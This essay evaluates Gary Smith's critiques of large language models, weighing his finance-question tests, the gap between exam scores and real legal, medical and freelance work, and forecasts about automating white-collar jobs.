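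They moved the study from Philadelphia to Boston and also changed the task. The students had to comment on the study and on the $20 million library programme that followed, while the chatbots had to summarise the findings and make recommendations. A statistics student told to comment on a study will probably look for a flaw in it, but someone told to summarise it may not. The comparison with students is therefore unfair, although a good assistant would still have mentioned that richer families might explain the link.

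The finance questions are better. In one of them, a healthy 25-year-old man can pay $765 a month for a life insurance policy that pays out $1 million when he dies, and he asks for the rate of return. The answer depends on when he dies. If he pays for n months, the monthly return i is the interest rate at which his payments would have grown to $1 million:

765 × ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1) / i = 1,000,000

If he dies after 20 years, he has paid $183,600 and the return is about 15% a year. If he dies after 55 years, at 80, he has paid $504,900 and the return is only about 2.3%.

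None of the chatbots pointed out that the return depends on how long he lives. ChatGPT divided the payout by the first year's premiums and reported a return of 11,878%, but the correct result of that division is about 10,893%. Copilot quoted a personal finance website's figure for a different kind of return, and Gemini divided the yearly cost by the payout.

The other finance question was about the first-year return on buying a $1 million house with $250,000 down. The buyer saves rent, and the house may gain value, but none of the chatbots accounted for either. Gemini counted the down payment, the full price of the house and the year's expenses as losses, and calculated a return of minus 530%.

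These are terrible answers, but three questions can't show how often the chatbots go wrong. Smith and Funk had no scoring scheme, and they didn't report how people did on the finance questions. ChatGPT 3.5 was also an odd choice a year after GPT-4 came out. Copilot did no better, though, and according to Mind Matters' *Universities Should Prioritize Critical Thinking Over Large Language Models*, it ran on GPT-4.

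In a later account of his finance tests, Mind Matters' *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt* (2024), Smith says that he gave each prompt once. LLM output is partly random, so the same question can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. Readers of Gelman's blog got mixed results with Smith's rotated tic-tac-toe board. In the comments on *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*, one reader reports repeated answers from OpenAI's o3-mini that the rotated game was different, while another got a correct explanation from o3-mini that rotation makes no strategic difference. The two readers had set up their conversations differently, and either transcript alone would have been misleading.

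Smith's tests improved. In March 2025 he and two Pomona students gave 12 financial questions to four newer models. They gave 1 point for correct analysis and arithmetic, half a point for correct analysis with mathematical errors, and 0 otherwise. Mind Matters' *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (2025) gives the totals as 5 for ChatGPT-4o, 4 for DeepSeek, 3 for Grok and 1.5 for Gemini. The test still had no human comparison, but a best score of 5 out of 12 is much more informative than a few strange answers.

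In the tests, different models also repeatedly made the mistake of ignoring when money changes hands. In 2024, all three chatbots preferred borrowing at 9% for one year to borrowing at 1% for ten, perhaps because the total interest is lower. In 2025, Smith asked about a $999.99 television that costs $175.50 a month for a year on a rent-to-own plan. All four models added up the payments correctly, but none worked out the interest rate, which is at least 166% a year. Bad luck on a single try is not a plausible explanation for several models making the same mistake on related questions.

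All four models did get one question right, about avoiding gift tax by paying a college directly. Smith and his students attributed this to advice the models had surely seen online. They may be right, but they didn't test this explanation, and Rhine went wrong by explaining away inconvenient results.

More recent research suggests that newer models give better financial advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) put questions written by real people to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated what would happen to someone who followed the advice for a lifetime. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the simulated people saved more, built a reserve for hard times and moved from shares to safer investments as they aged, much as economists recommend. The study doesn't overturn Smith's results, because a model could give sound general advice and still get an insurance calculation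 wrong. But it measures the consequences of the advice, which can't be done with a collection of odd transcripts.

Smith's tests show that popular chatbots gave confident, absurd answers to ordinary financial questions. One such answer refutes the claim that you can rely on a chatbot without checking, but it doesn't establish the much stronger claim in the Chronicle essay, where Smith and Funk list 11 critical thinking skills and say that LLMs "can do none of these things".

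Gelman thinks Smith's examples are a valuable corrective to hype, but he qualifies one of Smith's favourite conclusions, that you don't need an LLM if you know the answer and can't trust one if you don't. Gelman points out that experts often don't know the answer but can test an answer they are given, for instance by running code or looking up a reference.

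## Does passing an exam show that a model can do the job?

Even with an accurate percentile, a law firm wouldn't have known whether to give GPT-4 a case. In Mind Matters in February 2023, Smith set competence at specific tasks as the standard. By that standard, the value of an exam score depends on whether it predicts how well a model will do the work.

### What an exam score predicts

A test can be valid without resembling the job, as long as it measures the ability that people take it to measure. An eye test is nothing like flying a plane, but a pilot who fails one probably shouldn't fly. Similarly, someone who can answer the bar exam's questions from memory has usually spent years studying law, and can almost certainly also follow a long conversation with a client, remember it the next week and notice when a document is missing. The exam doesn't need to check those abilities, because nearly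 all candidates have them.

A model may have legal knowledge without the practical skills a lawyer needs. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lose their validity when a machine takes them. They add that professional exams stress subject knowledge over practical skills, and so "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at". Andreas Oranje (2023), who runs the testing programmes at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 didn't get a perfect score on the bar exam, because a system that draws on so much legal expertise should be able to work out all the answers.

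So we can't assume that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person, and this applies to Smith's puzzles as well as to exams. If a job applicant thought that rotating a tic-tac-toe board changed the game, you would worry about everything else they did. But a model's strange mistakes may be as poor a guide to its other abilities as its exam passes are.

### Smith's lawyer

Smith's main example of work that an LLM can't do is advising a client on a plea bargain. In February 2025, he asked readers of Mind Matters to imagine defending someone accused of murder. Just before the trial, the prosecutor offers a lighter sentence if the client pleads guilty to a lesser charge. An experienced lawyer considers the evidence, the jury, the prosecutor's skill and how the client might do as a witness, then tells the client how likely each outcome is.

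A lawyer advising a client on a plea deal has to use subjective probabilities, which are reasoned degrees of belief about one-off events. Suppose the client faces 20 years if convicted and the prosecutor offers 8. The lawyer can't look up the probability of conviction, p, in a database, because this jury has never heard this case. The expected sentence at trial is 20p years, which is more than 8 when p is above 40%, so the lawyer should probably recommend the deal if they put p at 60% and a trial if they put it at 25%.

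Smith used the example again in the February 2026 Mind Matters essay that quotes Clay Shirky's colleague on how little a lawyer's day resembles the LSAT. He said LLMs might do rote work, such as searching for precedents, "more efficiently if less accurately". But he claimed that no amount of training, even by experienced lawyers, could prepare an LLM to produce reliable subjective probabilities, negotiate a good deal or make a compelling argument to a jury.

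An LLM will give a probability when asked, so the dispute is about whether its probabilities are accurate. Testing that takes many verdicts. If a lawyer gives each of 100 defendants a 70% chance of conviction, juries should convict about 70 of them if the estimates are accurate. Smith doesn't report a test like this for either LLMs or lawyers.

GPT-5.2's critique, which Smith called "impressive" and Mind Matters printed in full, agrees with him that passing the LSAT doesn't make anyone a lawyer and that full automation within 18 months is implausible. But it calls his impossibility claim "too strong", because people don't calculate consistent probabilities either and rely on experience and rules of thumb. It adds that a model trained on thousands of plea negotiations, jury verdicts and judges' sentencing records might make surprisingly good estimates.

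That data would be hard to get. Lawyers usually negotiate pleas in private, and when a defendant takes a deal, nobody finds out what the jury would have decided. But human lawyers learn from the same incomplete evidence, and each sees far fewer cases. Nobody has shown Smith that LLMs are reliable at this task, which is a good reason not to trust them with it yet, but he hasn't shown that they could never learn it.

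### Does understanding matter?

According to the critique, if an LLM can follow long chains of legal reasoning, anticipate the other side's arguments and adjust its tone for a jury, clients may pay for it whether or not it understands the law, since "markets reward performance, not metaphysical understanding".

Montañez, whose article reprinted the critique, replied that correct answers don't prove understanding. Like Smith, he compares LLMs to students who memorise formulas without understanding them. He also thinks the critique was easy for GPT-5.2. The web is full of people accusing each other of overreaching, and the model's training data almost certainly included Smith's essays and books.

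In Montañez's best example, a user tells ChatGPT that they need to wash their car and that the car wash is 100 metres away, then asks whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT recommended walking. When the user asked how they would then wash the car, it told them to bring a small bag with their payment method. Montañez says the model followed the statistics, since people who ask whether to walk or drive usually care about distance. He argues that it uses the same mechanism when it gets an answer right.

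That last step is weak. An LLM produces every answer by predicting tokens, but the calculations behind those predictions may be very different. A shallow answer about a car wash doesn't show that the model's legal analysis is equally shallow. Montañez is also more cautious than Smith, and says he is reluctant to set hard limits on what AI will eventually do.

Smith is firmer in *Illusions*, his Mind Matters reply to the writer James Somers, who had asked how convincing an illusion of understanding must be before we stop calling it an illusion. Smith answered that it remains an illusion however convincing it is. He had asked GPT-5 six times to explain Will Rogers's joke that the Okies who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. The joke works if the people who left were below average for Oklahoma but above average for California. GPT-5 got it wrong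 five times. Those errors count against the claim that GPT-5 understands averages, but they are also odd if it only repeats the web, where thousands of pages explain the joke.

By Smith's own standard of competence, understanding matters only if it affects how well a model does the work. It could, because a system that relies on familiar patterns should do worst on unusual cases, and those are often the ones where people most need a good lawyer or doctor. We can test whether a model does worse on unusual cases without first agreeing on what understanding is.

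### Legal work

The most visible failures have been in court. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, or about three new cases a day. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 of them in the United States. Since mid-December, the list had grown by about five cases a day.

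The list supports Smith's warning that people trust computers too much, since the lawyers could have looked up the citations. But it doesn't show how often LLMs make things up, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without problems. Smith thinks lawyers have filed invented material "orders of magnitude more often" than courts have caught it, but this is a guess. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

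Courts expect lawyers to catch these mistakes. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, because the third had received the brief at the last minute.

Bad advice may be harder to check than a fake citation, and human supervision helps only if the supervisor knows what to look for. In Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?*, Smith reports that GPT-5, like the chatbots he tested in 2024, ignored the timing of payments and recommended borrowing $24,000 for one year at 10% over borrowing it for 20 years at 1%. Although Smith told his readers that the answer was wrong, a few checked the arithmetic, found it nearly right and still missed the mistake.

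Tests of legal software give a better idea of error rates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which reports that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These tools search for real documents before they answer, which is supposed to prevent hallucinations.

*AI might not be coming for lawyers' jobs anytime soon* describes another test, which used long legal problems and awarded points for meeting set criteria. The best model tested, GPT-5 Pro, got almost 50% of the points overall and 37% on the hardest problems. Models often made wrong legal judgments or reached the right conclusion through incomplete reasoning, which a multiple-choice exam would not have revealed. But 37% is hard to interpret without knowing what a good lawyer would score, and GPT-5 Pro is now well behind the best models.

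Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could get clients what they want. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes a lawyer's outputs, such as briefs and contracts, from outcomes, such as a good settlement. The bar exam and the legal benchmarks measure only outputs. The outcome of a lawsuit depends less on how good your lawyer is than on whether they are better than the other side's. If both sides use AI to write more and better briefs, neither may be any closer to winning.

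### Medical work

The strongest evidence that AI can do more than pass exams comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has to find the relevant facts itself rather than receive them all at once, as in a USMLE question. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and changes its working diagnosis as results come in.

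Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that when Microsoft announced an earlier version in 2025, it had tested only doctors who weren't allowed to look anything up. The new comparison is fairer, but the physicians were still generalists working alone. In a hospital, they could have referred the strangest cases to a specialist.

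The researchers also used more typical cases from an emergency department, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. That gap is hard to explain by the cases being too obscure for generalists. A system that could only answer exam questions would not have done this well.

But all the cases were simulated, and the study measured diagnoses rather than whether patients got better. Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale, writes in Science-Based Medicine that written cases come "tied in a bow", because someone has already decided which facts to include. He cites a study that tested models on 29 such cases. Every model failed more than 80% of the time at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, but less than 40% of the time at the final diagnosis. The models in that study were older, but Novella is right that real patients are harder to deal with than written cases.

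Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people describe the symptoms. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

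When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models did so in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out important symptoms. The participants then had to pick from the models' suggestions, many of which were wrong, and fewer than 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant condition. Participants with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions and no better at deciding what to do.

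Some of this was the users' fault, but a doctor's job includes asking patients about symptoms they haven't mentioned. The models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether exam scores predict this kind of performance. They gave the models 236 questions, based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same medical conditions as the scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. This is much better evidence against relying on exam results than any of Smith's puzzles.

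The researchers then replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were a poor guide to how real people would do, which is a reason for caution about Microsoft's simulated cases. But Bean and colleagues ran their study in 2024 with models that are now old, and their participants were only imagining they were ill. A newer system that asks better questions might do much better.

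People with medical training may also get more out of a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with an LLM got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them separately. That will be a much better test of whether MAI-DxO can do a doctor's job.

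### Freelance work and the forecast for 2027

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Smith's standard of competence at specific tasks. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the professionals did. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

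By October 2025, LLMs had been passing professional exams for two and a half years, yet the best agent still failed almost every project in the index. The exam results had therefore told us very little about whether models could do this kind of work. But agents' scores have risen since then, so it is risky to treat a model's current failures as permanent. The index also covers only work that ends in a product someone can inspect. It leaves out work such as advising on a plea bargain, where the advice may look sensible even if the adviser has completely misjudged the jury.

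In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that most tasks done at a computer by lawyers, accountants and other white-collar workers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Smith called this prediction "unrealistic blather", offered to bet against it and promised to assess it after 18 months, around August 2027.

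Smith compared the forecast to Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Smith points out that demand for radiologists is now stronger than ever. But software can beat professionals at an important task without replacing them. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI read chest X-rays better than radiologists did, whether or not they had its help.

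The same thing could happen with legal work. Angelo (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* that lawyers and accountants were mostly trying AI on narrow tasks, such as reviewing documents, with small productivity gains. Curl and colleagues note that rules against practising law without a licence may keep AI out of work it could do. Smith will therefore have to separate what AI can do from what firms have automated. If LLMs can do most of a lawyer's tasks by August 2027 but firms still pay people to do them, Suleyman's forecast will be wrong, and so will much of what Smith has said about why lawyers are safe.
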